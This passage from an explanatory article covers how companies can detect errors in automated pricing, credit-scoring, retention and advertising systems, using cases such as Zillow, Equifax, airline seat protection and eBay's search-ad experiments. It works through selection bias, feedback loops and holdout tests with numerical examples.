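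If this is true, much of the overpayment came from managers who overrode the algorithm to buy more homes rather than deferring to it. Like Zara's managers, they would have been pursuing a different goal from the one the software was meant to achieve. The investors also alleged that Zillow had started making initial offers in some markets without a pricing expert, which would be better evidence that the company trusted the algorithm too much.

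No trial has settled whether Zillow's losses came from drift, deliberate overbidding or both. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the company agreed to the payment in October 2026 to end the case. The French version, *Zillow va verser 212,5 millions de dollars pour régler un recours collectif* (Stempel), adds that Zillow admitted no wrongdoing and that a judge still had to approve the deal.

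It is also unclear when Zillow's staff first realised they were overpaying. On 18 October 2021, Zillow confirmed it had stopped buying more homes and blamed a backlog of renovations. On 31 October, analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid. They could see this by comparing each home's purchase price with its listing price, without a better forecasting model.

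### How an unbiased model can overpay

An automated buyer can lose money even if its valuations are right on average and the market does not change. In an invented example, a company values 1,000 homes, each worth $300,000. It values half of them 5% too high and half 5% too low, and offers to buy each home at its valuation. Owners have a rough idea of what their homes are worth, so they accept high offers more often than low ones.

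| | Valued 5% too high | Valued 5% too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homes | 500 | 500 |
| Offer | $315,000 | $285,000 |
| Share of owners who accept | 60% | 20% |
| Homes bought | 300 | 100 |
| Total paid above or below true value | $4.5 million above | $1.5 million below |

The company overpays by $3 million for 400 homes, or $7,500 each. Its model's average error is zero across all 1,000 homes, so a test on the whole market would miss the bias, which appears only among the homes the company bought.

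If the valuations are wrong by an amount *e* in either direction, and owners accept a share *h* of the high offers and *l* of the low ones, the average overpayment in this example is:

*e* × (*h* − *l*) ÷ (*h* + *l*)

The overpayment here is $15,000 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or $7,500. If the model's errors doubled to 10% and owners accepted offers at the same rates, the overpayment would double to $15,000. In practice it would probably more than double, because owners would find it easier to recognise a very good or very bad offer. A less predictable market can therefore cause losses even if the model remains unbiased.

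Reducing every offer by $7,500 would solve the problem only if owners kept accepting at the same rates. If they instead accepted 50% of the high offers and 10% of the low ones, the company would buy 300 homes and still pay $2,500 too much on average. It would need to measure the overpayment again after each change to its offers.

Selection of this kind could have contributed to Zillow's losses, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. The same thing can happen whenever the other side can choose which offers to accept. A lender that underestimates some applicants' risk will offer them cheap loans, which they are especially likely to accept. An advertiser wins more auctions for the advertising space that its software has overvalued. Lenders and advertisers should therefore measure their models' errors on the deals they made, as well as on all the cases they assessed.

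### Checks on the way in

A company should start by checking data before the system acts on it or learns from it. For each field, it can set a plausible range, a maximum share of missing values and a maximum age. It should count missing values before any software fills them in with zeros or averages, because afterwards the data will look complete.

It should also check each source separately. Suppose one customer supplies 10% of the data, and 40% of that customer's records are wrong. The overall error rate rises by only four percentage points, which may pass unnoticed, but a check on that customer's records would make the fault obvious. Such a check might have helped Unity, depending on what was wrong with its customer's data.

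Range checks miss values that are wrong but possible. If the garden-tools retailer held back any competitor's price below half its own, it would still accept the £59 battery as a match for its £89 hedge trimmer. Raising the limit to 70% would catch that error but also hold back some genuine sale prices. At Equifax, the fixed date could have passed a range check because it could have been a valid date. Requiring the calculation date to match the current date would have caught the problem on the first day.

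### Comparing the output with something simple

The next check is to compare the system's output with a simple rule, such as last year's sales for the same week, cost plus the usual margin, or recent sale prices on the same street. The rule can be less accurate than the model, as long as it tends to fail for different reasons. If both use the same faulty data feed, their results will match and both will be wrong. A large gap between the results doesn't prove that the model is wrong, but somebody should be able to explain it.

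When a company changes its code, the previous version is an even better comparison. Before release, the company can run the same 10,000 files through both versions and examine every difference that the change was not supposed to cause. Equifax made a broadly similar comparison when it analyzed how scores had shifted, but only after lenders had received them.

After release, the company should watch how outputs are distributed within groups of similar cases. In a hypothetical example, a lender scores 10,000 applicants a day, and a fault takes 20 points off the scores of the 5% who have an old missed payment. The average score falls by 20 points among those 500 applicants but by only one point overall, which could be less than it moves on an ordinary day.

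Lenders often summarise such changes with the population stability index. They sort the scores into bands and compare each band's earlier share of applicants, *b*, with its current share, *a*:

index = sum over all bands of (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* ÷ *b*)

A common rule of thumb is that an index value below 0.1 needs no action. Suppose the low, middle and high bands used to contain 20%, 60% and 20% of applicants, and now contain 30%, 55% and 15%. The index is only 0.06, but if the lender refuses everyone in the low band, its refusal rate has risen from 20% to 30%. The lender should therefore also track its refusal rate directly.

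A real change in customers can also shift the distribution. An advertising campaign might attract younger applicants with shorter credit histories, whose lower scores could be correct. To find out whether the model is still accurate, the lender has to see who repays.

### Waiting for outcomes

Outcomes are the most direct test of a prediction, but they arrive late, and the first ones can be misleading. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought more than three homes for every one it sold, so its sales that quarter gave little evidence about most of its recent purchases. Homes that sell quickly may also be the ones a company priced best. A company should therefore group results by the date of the decision and note how many in each group are still unknown. For July purchases, for example, it might report that 30% have sold at a small profit and 70% have not sold.

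Early signs can reveal errors before the final results are known. A company that buys and resells homes can compare asking prices with purchase prices, as KeyBanc did, and a lender can count borrowers who miss their first payment. An advertiser needs its own measure of results, because the results that advertising platforms report can be wrong.

### Limits that stop the process

Some errors are too expensive to leave in place while people investigate. The retailer might stop automatic price changes if more than 5% of its prices move by over 20% in a day, or if any price falls below cost without approval. It also needs a fallback, such as yesterday's prices, and someone with the authority to restart the system after finding the cause. That person's sales target shouldn't depend on a quick restart.

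Limits should apply to unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones. In September 2021, a Zillow executive told investors that the company wanted its profit or loss per home to stay within 200 basis points, or 2%. In the second quarter it had made a profit of 576 basis points, a good part of which he attributed to rising house prices (Zilly). That profit was a sign that results could land far outside the intended range. By November, Zillow (2021) was reporting a swing from that profit to a loss of between 500 and 700 basis points. A range like this becomes a halting limit only if a result outside it, in either direction, pauses something, such as new offers, until someone has explained the result.

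Limits also need to cover purchases a company has agreed to but not completed. After Zillow stopped making new purchases in October, it still expected heavy losses, mostly on homes it would buy in the fourth quarter, presumably because it had already agreed to buy them. A cap on completed purchases would have come too late for those homes. Capping the total value of signed contracts and unsold homes instead would limit how much the company could lose before it learned whether its prices were right.

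### Missed faults and false alarms

Every automatic check needs a threshold, and a stricter one catches faults sooner but produces more false alarms. In an invented example, a company checks 50 measures every day, such as the average price in each product group. It raises an alarm when a measure is more than a set number of standard deviations from its usual value. A standard deviation describes how much the measure usually varies. The table assumes that the measures follow a normal distribution and each day is independent of the last.

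| Alarm rule | False alarms per year | Average days to detect a fault of 2 standard deviations | Average days to detect a fault of 1 standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily value more than 2 standard deviations from normal | 830 | 2 | 6 |
| Daily value more than 3 standard deviations from normal | 49 | 6 | 44 |
| Weekly average more than 3 of its own standard deviations from normal | 7 | 7 | 19 |

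The first rule produces more than two false alarms a day, and staff may soon learn to dismiss them. The second is less disruptive, but a small fault would last six weeks on average before being detected, twice as long as the scoring error at Equifax. Weekly averages find small faults sooner than the second rule and raise fewer false alarms, because random daily movements partly cancel out while the fault remains. But they detect large faults more slowly, so a company could check daily for large movements and weekly for small ones.

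The right threshold also depends on what an alarm does. A message asking an analyst to look at a chart takes up only a few minutes, so it can go out fairly often. Stopping all purchases for a day is much more disruptive, but halting early still makes sense if the next day's purchases could lose a lot of money and the company can't reverse them. Real data rarely follows these assumptions exactly, since sales vary by season and one fault can affect many measures at once. A company can test its rules on last year's records by counting the false alarms and adding artificial faults to see how long each rule takes to detect them.

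### Treating complaints as evidence

Complaints can reveal faults that all these checks miss, because the person complaining may have evidence that the system doesn't, such as a receipt or a bank statement. But they reveal only some errors. Homeowners who sold to Zillow for more than their homes were worth had no reason to complain, and most of the people whose scores Equifax lowered probably didn't know. So a company can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its system is working.

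Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month from people who said their credit files were wrong. For most disputes about debts, it contacted the lender or debt collector that had supplied the information and received a two-digit code in reply. According to the CFPB, Equifax accepted the reply without review in the vast majority of disputes, even when documents from the customer contradicted it. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous unless they included new information. Equifax could therefore dismiss people's complaints because it had failed to correct the error the first time.

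This is much stronger evidence of over-trust than the scoring error. Equifax had built deference to other companies' answers into an almost fully automated process, so this isn't a typical case of automation bias, but the process didn't take into account contrary evidence that was available. The settlement requires Equifax to identify illogical replies, examine a sample of repeat disputes every month, and track how often each supplier's information leads to another dispute. A retailer could similarly count complaints by supplier, product group and software version.

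The UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system shows how much harm can follow when an organisation disbelieves complaints. From around 2000, Horizon showed shortfalls in the accounts of many local branches. The sub-postmasters who ran them said they could not explain the missing money, and many blamed the system. The Post Office demanded repayment and prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions.

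The Post Office used Horizon's figures as evidence against people who were disputing them. Its investigators and prosecutors trusted the system too much, but that does not fully explain what happened, because some people at the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, knew about bugs while prosecutions continued.

A company should test a complaint about a system against records that the system didn't produce, such as bank deposits or a physical stock count. The person who runs the test should not report to the system's owner. The company should also look at similar complaints together, because a fault that affects many people can look like individual error when each case is reviewed alone. In an invented example, about one branch in 1,000 normally reports an unexplained shortfall each month. After a software update at 300 branches, 12 of them report one. The company would normally expect fewer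 than one report from those branches, so it should investigate the update before accusing the managers of theft.

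## Finding errors that the system's own results conceal

Complaints, bank deposits and stock counts are useful checks because the system didn't produce them. Sales and repayments are often less independent, because the system's decisions determine which ones the company sees. Wrong decisions can therefore produce results that agree with them, and even someone who checks the figures carefully every week won't notice the error. This can happen without drift, in a market that never changes. It can also happen without automation bias, because the contrary evidence may not exist until the company acts to create it.

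### Reserving fewer and fewer full-fare seats

An airline that sells too many cheap seats to early bookers has none left for late bookers who would pay full fare. If it holds back too many, some fly empty. Airlines call the number of seats they hold back the protection level. A rule that Littlewood published in 1972 sets it for two fares. The airline reserves the largest number of seats *y* for which:

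P(*D* ≥ *y*) ≥ cheap fare ÷ full fare

Here *D* is the demand for full-fare tickets. With fares of £100 and £300, the airline reserves a 50th seat only if it estimates at least a one-in-three chance that 50 or more people will buy full-fare tickets.

The airline must estimate those chances from its own records. After each flight, it adds the number of full-fare tickets sold to its history, re-estimates the distribution of *D*, and applies the rule again to set the protection level for the next flight. The rule assumes that *D* doesn't depend on how many cheap seats are on offer, but some people who would pay full fare buy a cheap ticket when they can get one.

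In an invented example, a plane has 100 seats and 90 customers want to fly. The first 20 to book will only buy cheap tickets. The next 40 are flexible, so they buy cheap tickets if any remain and otherwise pay full fare. The last 30 only buy full-fare tickets. For simplicity, assume the airline expects full-fare demand to equal the previous flight's full-fare sales. Under the rule, it then reserves exactly that many seats. It begins by reserving 80, which happens to be the best possible number.

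| Flight | Seats reserved | Cheap tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 70 | £23,000 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 60 | £21,000 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 50 | £19,000 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | 30 | £15,000 |

Ten reserved seats fly empty on the first flight, so the airline reserves ten fewer on the second. Ten flexible customers take the extra cheap seats, full-fare sales fall to 60, and the airline reserves fewer seats again. By the sixth flight, only the 30 customers who never buy cheap tickets are paying full fare. Revenue has fallen by 35%, although the customers are the same. The forecast was ten seats too high on each of the first five flights and is now right, so a manager who monitors forecast accuracy would see an improvement.

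In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) proved limit theorems for this process, giving conditions under which repeated updating drives the protection level towards a fixed value, often a low one. The theorems assume a forecasting method that would settle on the right distribution if the data were stable, so the result doesn't depend on poor forecasting. The damage comes from combining a wrong assumption about customers with repeated updates from data that the airline's own decisions have shaped.

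The decline is not inevitable. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a thesis that restates the theorems, covers a simple case in which every customer is flexible, the number of customers never changes, and the airline records every request, even after the plane is full. The protection level falls to zero if there are fewer customers than seats, stays where it began if the numbers are equal, and rises until everyone pays full fare if there are more customers than seats.

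Eijken also works through an example of a plane with 60 seats and 50 flexible customers, where the airline estimates demand from all its past flights. Revenue eventually falls by 75%, but the decline takes 256 flights, and revenue stays the same for the 192 flights before the final drop. Estimating from a long history slows the decline, which makes it harder to notice.

Having more customers than seats doesn't always protect the airline. In a conference paper, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a flight with 100 seats and about 150 customers. The best protection level was 95. If the airline had used its mistaken model without updating it, it would have chosen 70. When it kept updating the model from its sales, the protection level fell to the worst possible value. This happened partly because the airline recorded sales, not requests. Once the cheap seats have sold out, full-fare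 sales can't exceed the number of seats reserved, so the airline can learn from its sales that it reserved too many seats, but never that it reserved too few.

Shops can make the same mistake with stock. If a product sells out, recorded sales are lower than demand, so the forecast falls, and the shop orders less and sells out again. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) reproduces this decline with a standard forecasting method, but adds that a real inventory manager would correct such forecasts. A manager who remembers the empty shelf has information missing from the sales records, which is a good reason to override the forecast.

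Airlines can reduce the problem by modelling how customers move between fares, as *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) does. In Eijken's simulations, extending the rule to allow for this switching weakened the spiral but didn't eliminate it. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) uses a version of Littlewood's rule to decide how many premium seats to release to economy passengers, and still assumes that the number released doesn't affect demand for premium tickets. That may be true on some routes, but premium sales alone can't confirm it.

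### The applicants a lender turned away

A lender learns whether the people it accepted repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. Suppose it uses a model to screen 1,000 applications, accepts 500, and sees 475 of those borrowers repay. The model was correct for 95% of the people accepted. The lender's repayment records would be the same whether all 500 refused applicants would have defaulted, which would make the model correct for 97.5% of all applicants, or all 500 would have repaid, which would make it correct for 47.5%.

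Testing a new model on accepted applicants is misleading for another reason. The old model has already removed most of the people it scored as risky, so the test is easier than actual use. The safest third of accepted applicants is a safer group than the safest third of all applicants.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that repeatedly accepted applicants, observed their repayments and retrained its model. Tests on accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of the loans the model chose would go bad, but the figure was about 21% among applicants who represented the whole population.

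They also had unusual real data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 66% of those loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way. The model was clearly reducing risk, but data from accepted applicants made applicants as a whole look much safer than they were.

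Running a credit model on refused applicants does not show whether the refusals were correct. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, ran its model on 264 rejected applicants. The model rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, and the paper concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But nobody observed whether these businesses would have repaid. The result shows that the model's ratings match the earlier decisions, and the model was trained only on businesses that those decisions had approved.

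Sales teams face a worse version of this problem, because they often record a missing outcome as a failure. In an invented example, software scores 1,000 potential customers and the team calls the top 200. Thirty of those 200 buy (15%), as do four of the 800 it never calls (0.5%). The calls may have produced most of this difference, even though the software appears to have separated good prospects from bad ones. When the software next retrains, it will treat the 796 people who didn't buy as examples of poor prospects, even though the team never called them.

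Recommendation systems can create similar data, since a product that customers rarely see gets few clicks. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) compares such loops with errors that AI systems write into their own memory, and argues that where a loop settles matters more than how good any single prediction is. On the airline's sixth flight, for example, the forecast was perfect but revenue was at its lowest.

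Customers can also disappear from the data when they stop using a product. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using products that work less well for them. The product's average accuracy among its remaining users may then rise, even though it hasn't become more accurate for any of them.

### Scores that cause what they predict

A score can also change the outcome it predicts. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) measured this effect using a 14-day cut-off in how American credit scores count inquiries from lenders. An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Among people with earlier serious problems on their credit records, it raised the default rate over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points, but it had no such effect on people with clean records.

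For the people with earlier problems, the researchers estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. A scoring company that measures its success by forecast accuracy has a reason to limit the defaults its scores cause, but those defaults improve its results if it measures how well the scores separate defaulters from everyone else.

### Predicting who will leave, and whom an offer will keep

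Even a prediction that is accurate for everyone can lead to bad decisions if it is a prediction of the wrong thing. Companies often predict which customers are likely to leave and send offers to those at highest risk, but an offer is worth sending only if it changes what the customer does.

In an invented example, customer A has an 80% chance of leaving, which an offer would reduce to 78%. Customer B has a 30% chance, which the offer would reduce to 18%. A ranking by risk picks A. Suppose that each offer costs £10 and keeping a customer is worth £200:

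| 1,000 customers like | Risk without offer | Risk with offer | Customers kept by the offer | Profit from the offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 78% | 20 | −£6,000 |
| B | 30% | 18% | 120 | £14,000 |

A would be the better target only if keeping A were worth more than six times as much as keeping B.

The campaign's results would not reveal the mistake. If the company sends offers to 1,000 customers like A and 780 of them leave, the model seems to have been right to call them high-risk. The company can't see that 800 would have left without the offers.

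In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used field experiments to challenge the practice of targeting customers by their risk of leaving. She argued that companies should instead choose customers by how much they respond to a retention effort (American Marketing Association, 2019). *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* also takes into account the cost of the offer and the customer's later spending. In two field experiments, campaigns designed this way were significantly more profitable than ones based on competing models.

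A retention campaign can drive customers away. Iyengar described to Knowledge at Wharton a telecom campaign in which 10% of the customers contacted had left two months later, compared with 6% of a control group. He suggests that contact from the company may prompt people to look for a better deal elsewhere. Without the control group, the company might have taken the 10% as proof that it had contacted the right people.

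### Acting against the system's advice at random

The most direct remedy is to go against the system's advice in a small, randomly chosen share of cases and record what happens. Random selection makes these cases representative of the larger group that the system would have treated differently. For example, the sales team could call 40 people chosen at random from the 800 it normally ignores. If five of them buy, the rate is 12.5%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 26%. The low end is still more than ten times the 0.5% that the team had recorded.

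The test has to differ enough from normal practice to reveal the error. By its sixth flight, the airline reserves 30 seats. If it reserved 40 on a few random flights, it would still sell 30 full-fare tickets, because there would be enough cheap seats for every flexible customer. The manager would conclude that the system was right. Reserving 60 would bring in £19,000 instead of £15,000 and show that the system had been losing full-fare sales. The airline should compare total revenue on the test flights and the normal flights, and record the randomly chosen levels so that it knows which sales came from the test.

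To test a retention offer, the company withholds it from some customers it would normally contact and sends it to some it would normally leave alone. It then compares departure rates with and without the offer among similar customers. With 1,000 customers like B in each group, a reduction of 12 percentage points would stand out clearly from chance. But the effect on customers like A is only two points, and the company would need about 3,200 of them in each group to shrink the margin of error to that size. It may not need that much precision if even the top of the estimated range is too small to cover the offer's cost.

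In lending, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested the effect of approving a random share of the applicants a model would refuse. In experiments on three real datasets, approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to show how severe the problem was, at almost no cost. Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of these applicants, but approving some improved its decisions about whom to refuse, so a manager who had only the accuracy figure would cancel the test.

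A real lender should still budget for losses. If the 1,967 random loans in Monedo's data had gone bad at the same rate as its ordinary loans, about 530 fewer would have gone bad. In a hypothetical case, a lender would normally refuse 4,000 people a year but approves 2% of them, or 80, at random. It earns £100 from each loan that is repaid and loses £500 on each default. If 48 of the 80 default, the test costs £20,800. The default rate is 60%, with an interval of about 49% to 70%, well above the lender's break-even rate of about 17%. The lender then has good evidence that refusing these people as a group makes financial sense, but 80 loans are too few to learn much about smaller groups among them, such as young people with short credit histories.

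The lender could learn more for the same money by approving a larger share of applicants just below the cut-off, where its decision is most uncertain and expected losses are lower. If it approves 10% of those applicants and 1% of the rest, it has to count each approved applicant near the cut-off as 10 refused applicants and each of the others as 100. It could also cut its losses by making the test loans smaller, but people may find a small loan easier to repay, so the results might not apply to loans of the usual size.

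### Limits on random lending

A failed test can also harm the borrower, who may face fees, debt collection and a damaged credit record after defaulting. Duarte and Fonseca's results suggest that a lower score can itself lead to further defaults. I think a lender should therefore randomise only in the applicant's favour, by approving some people it would have refused. Refusing qualified people at random would harm them unnecessarily, because the lender can already see how accepted borrowers repay.

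Random approval also can't replace the checks that the law requires. Many countries oblige lenders to assess whether a borrower can afford a loan, and applicants who fail that assessment should not enter the draw. The test then provides no data on those people, but the lender couldn't lawfully lend to them anyway. Within the eligible group, the draw must not depend on protected characteristics such as ethnicity. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) notes that authorities supervise AI credit scoring as a high-risk application, so a lender should get legal advice and document the design before the test begins.

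The stakes are lower in sales and retention, where calling a low-scoring prospect or withholding a discount does little harm. Random prices can annoy customers who compare what they paid, so an airline would do better to vary the number of seats it reserves from flight to flight than to show different fares to two people booking the same flight.

### When randomising is impossible

A company can sometimes measure the effect of a decision without running an experiment, by using a cut-off it already applies. If it sends retention offers to everyone with a predicted risk above 70%, it can compare customers at 71% with customers at 69%, who are nearly identical apart from the offer. This measures the offer's effect close to the cut-off but not for customers with a risk of 30%, who may respond quite differently. The method also doesn't work for refused loans, because the refused applicants have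 no repayments to observe.

Lenders can instead try to infer what refused applicants would have done, a practice called reject inference. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether the practice brings moderate improvements or any benefit is due to chance. Monedo's random loans let Kozodoi and colleagues test several methods properly. The table gives the share of bad loans among the applicants each resulting model ranked safest, averaged over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%.

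| How the lender treats refused applicants in training | Bad loans among those the model would accept |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores them | 23.9% |
| Assumes they would all default | 31.4% |
| Infers outcomes from credit bureau scores | 25.1% |
| Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble typical applicants | 23.5% |
| Infers outcomes only for selected refused applicants (the researchers' own method) | 22.1% |

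Two of the four corrections made the model worse, and the best one reduced bad loans by less than two percentage points. Assuming that everyone the lender refused would have defaulted harmed the model most, and the sales team makes the same assumption about people it never calls.

Inference was more useful for judging a model than for training one. The researchers' evaluation method takes each refused applicant's probability of default from an existing score. A computer uses those probabilities to draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, calculates the model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together, then repeats this many times and averages the results. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in the estimated bad-loan rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The existing score may be wrong, but in the researchers' simulations even a poor one gave better estimates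 than ignoring refused applicants. The lender must keep data about people it turned away, which raises privacy questions.

More advanced statistics can't always supply the missing information. One family of methods needs a characteristic that helps predict repayment but, given the repayment outcome and the other recorded facts, played no part in the decision to accept. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable characteristic of this kind in either. This is because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps.

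Another option is to borrow outcomes from similar cases. *SR-Fraud* (2026) examined card payments, where nobody learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. It used a proxy for the missing outcomes to decide which blocked payments to release, then repeated the test with the true labels. Both versions released the same category of payments. Compared with the original model, the share of fraud caught rose by 12.3 percentage points with the proxy and by 15.0 with the true labels. The paper cautions that the proxy doesn't show whether any individual blocked payment was fraudulent.

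If none of these methods is available, the lender can at least report a range. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the model's accuracy is between 47.5% and 97.5%, depending on how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted. If the lender can justify assuming that at least half of them would have, the lower figure rises to 72.5%. Whoever approves the model can then see how much of its claimed accuracy depends on that assumption.

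## Testing what automated advertising adds to sales

A retention campaign can look successful because the company never sees what its customers would have done without the offer. Advertising reports have the same weakness, because they count people who bought after seeing an advertisement even if they would have bought anyway. To know whether advertising pays, a company needs to know its incremental effect, meaning the sales that would not have occurred without it. This matters more as platforms take over campaign decisions, because the company selling the advertising and deciding how to use it also reports how well it worked.

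### What the advertiser still decides

Traditionally, a marketer chose who should see an advertisement, where it should appear and how much to pay. In an automated campaign, she sets a budget and a goal, such as purchases, and usually supplies text, pictures and video. When someone opens a page or app with space for an advertisement, the platform's software estimates how likely that person is to buy, picks an advertisement and bids for the space. The platform later reports the purchases it credits to the campaign.

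Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its automated campaigns Advantage+. A campaign qualifies as Advantage+ only if Meta can distribute the budget, widen the audience and use every placement, according to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026). An advertiser who excludes one placement in the campaign's settings loses that status for the whole campaign. Google's nearest equivalent, Performance Max, buys space on Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other Google services through a single campaign (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Performance Max*).

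| Decision | Meta's Advantage+ | Google's Performance Max |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees the advertisement | Meta decides, within limits such as location and minimum age | Google decides, and treats the advertiser's description of likely buyers as a hint |
| Where it appears | Any eligible place on Meta's services and partner apps | Any eligible Google service |
| How much to bid | Meta decides, with optional limits on cost or return | Google decides, with an optional target for cost or return |
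| What it looks like | Meta picks among versions and can alter them | Google combines the supplied material and can write text or make a video |

According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, Google also automates attribution, the decision about which advertisements get credit for a sale. Advertisers can still block search terms and brand names, and stop Google from sending people to a different page of their website from the one they chose.

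Meta and Google are changing some of the controls advertisers still have. Meta used to let advertisers cap the share of a campaign's budget spent on existing customers, but its new campaign structure has no equivalent. In August 2026, Google began pushing Performance Max campaigns with limited budgets towards the advertiser's target cost, even if they had been achieving a lower cost. A retailer paying $40 per sale that had entered $50 as a ceiling could end up paying closer to $50.

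Ordinary search advertising is moving the same way. Google's AI Max feature can match advertisements to searches that the advertiser never listed. The consultancy Smarter Ecommerce analyzed 383 million ad displays and found that, in campaigns using AI Max, more than a quarter of the displays credited to "exact match" keywords had come through AI Max's own matching (reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads AI Max Is Making More Decisions For You*). In October 2026, Meta announced that its business assistant, which had mainly given advice, would be able to change an advertisement's targeting and budget (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*).

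### Crediting advertising with other people's purchases

Suppose someone has decided to buy a hedge trimmer and searches for a garden-tools retailer by name. The retailer's advertisement appears above the ordinary link to its website, so he clicks the advertisement. The platform records a sale and the retailer pays for the click, although the ordinary link would have taken him to the same page at no charge to the retailer.

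Automation can make this problem worse because software that targets likely buyers will reach many people who are about to buy anyway. In this invented example, the retailer can spend $2,000 to show advertisements either to 10,000 people who recently visited its website or to 10,000 who have never heard of it. The platform counts every buyer who saw an advertisement as a result of the advertising.

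| 10,000 people | Would buy without advertising | Buy with advertising | Reported cost per sale | Cost per incremental sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent visitors | 1,000 | 1,040 | $1.92 | $50 |
| New people | 40 | 100 | $20 | $33 |

The report makes the recent visitors look ten times as good a target, but advertising to new people produces more additional sales for the same money. If the software learns from reported sales, it will move the budget to the visitors, which will lower the reported cost per sale. A marketer who watches that figure will think the campaign is improving.

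Google states that Performance Max's attribution favours the ad interactions that add most to sales. That is the right aim, but an advertiser can't confirm from the campaign's report that the software achieves it. To check, someone has to compare people who could see the advertising with similar people who could not.

### What happened when eBay stopped advertising

The auction site eBay made this comparison on a large scale. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report a series of experiments with its search advertising. eBay first stopped buying advertisements for searches that included its own name on Microsoft's search engine, MSN, but continued to buy them on Google.

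Total clicks from MSN to eBay then fell by 5.6%, according to the paper's *Supplement* (2015). But clicks from Google also fell over the same period, so most of the drop was seasonal. After correcting for this, the researchers found that eBay had lost only about 0.5% of the clicks. Nearly everyone who would have clicked on an advertisement had clicked on the free link instead. Without Google's figures for comparison, the 5.6% drop would have made the advertising look more effective than it was.

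eBay also advertised on searches for products, such as "used guitar", which people make without any particular shop in mind. To test these advertisements, it stopped them in some parts of the United States and kept them running elsewhere. A simple analysis of past spending and sales had implied a return of more than 4,100%, and adjusting for differences between places and dates still left it above 1,600%. The experiment put the return at −63%, which means that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent. The 95% interval ran from −124% to −3%. (A return below −100% would mean that the advertising reduced sales, which is unlikely, so that end of the interval mostly reflects the limits of the data.)

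The large difference arose because people search most when they are already inclined to buy. The ads did bring in new and infrequent users. But most of the money was spent on frequent users, whose purchases the ads didn't change, so the average return was negative.

Few companies are as well known as eBay was, so other advertisers' returns may not be negative. A small shop may lose customers if it stops advertising on searches for its own name while its rivals continue to. The experiments also measured short-term sales, not any lasting effect on people who saw the advertisements. Still, the results suggest starting with separate tests of advertising to existing customers and on searches for the retailer's own name. A retailer can also use Performance Max's brand exclusions to keep that campaign from advertising on searches for its name.

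### Why adjusting the figures isn't enough

A company can try to estimate an advertisement's effect without an experiment by comparing people who saw it with people who didn't, and adjusting for age, past purchases and other differences. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, using 15 experiments at Facebook with 500 million observations of users. Facebook had randomly withheld each campaign from some people, so the researchers knew roughly what effect it had. They then tried to estimate the same effects without the control groups, using statistical adjustment. In half of the experiments, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three, whichever method they used.

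Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer tried again with better data in *Close Enough?* (2023), using 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase in the experiments was 5%. Their best method, which used machine learning, gave a median estimate of 24%, and an older matching method gave 64%.

Facebook decides who sees an advertisement partly by predicting how people will respond to it, and only people who use Facebook that day can see it. Those who see the advertisement therefore differ from those who don't in ways that even 5,000 recorded facts may not capture. An ordinary advertiser has far fewer facts. The size of the error also varied from campaign to campaign, so the advertiser can't correct its platform's figures by dividing them all by five.

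### A holdout test with numbers

As with retention offers, withholding the advertising from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout group, is more reliable. In an invented example, a platform reports that a retailer's $50,000 campaign produced 1,000 sales, or $50 per sale. The retailer had arranged for the platform to divide two million people at random into two equal groups and show the campaign to only one. In the group shown the campaign, 0.50% of people bought something, compared with 0.45% in the holdout group.

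The groups therefore made 5,000 and 4,500 purchases, and the advertising added 500 sales, not 1,000. Each one cost $100. Chance affects how many people in each group happen to buy, so the 500 is only an estimate. With *n* people in each group and purchase rates *p* and *q*, the 95% interval for the number of incremental sales is:

*n*(*p* − *q*) ± 1.96 × √(*n p*(1 − *p*) + *n q*(1 − *q*))

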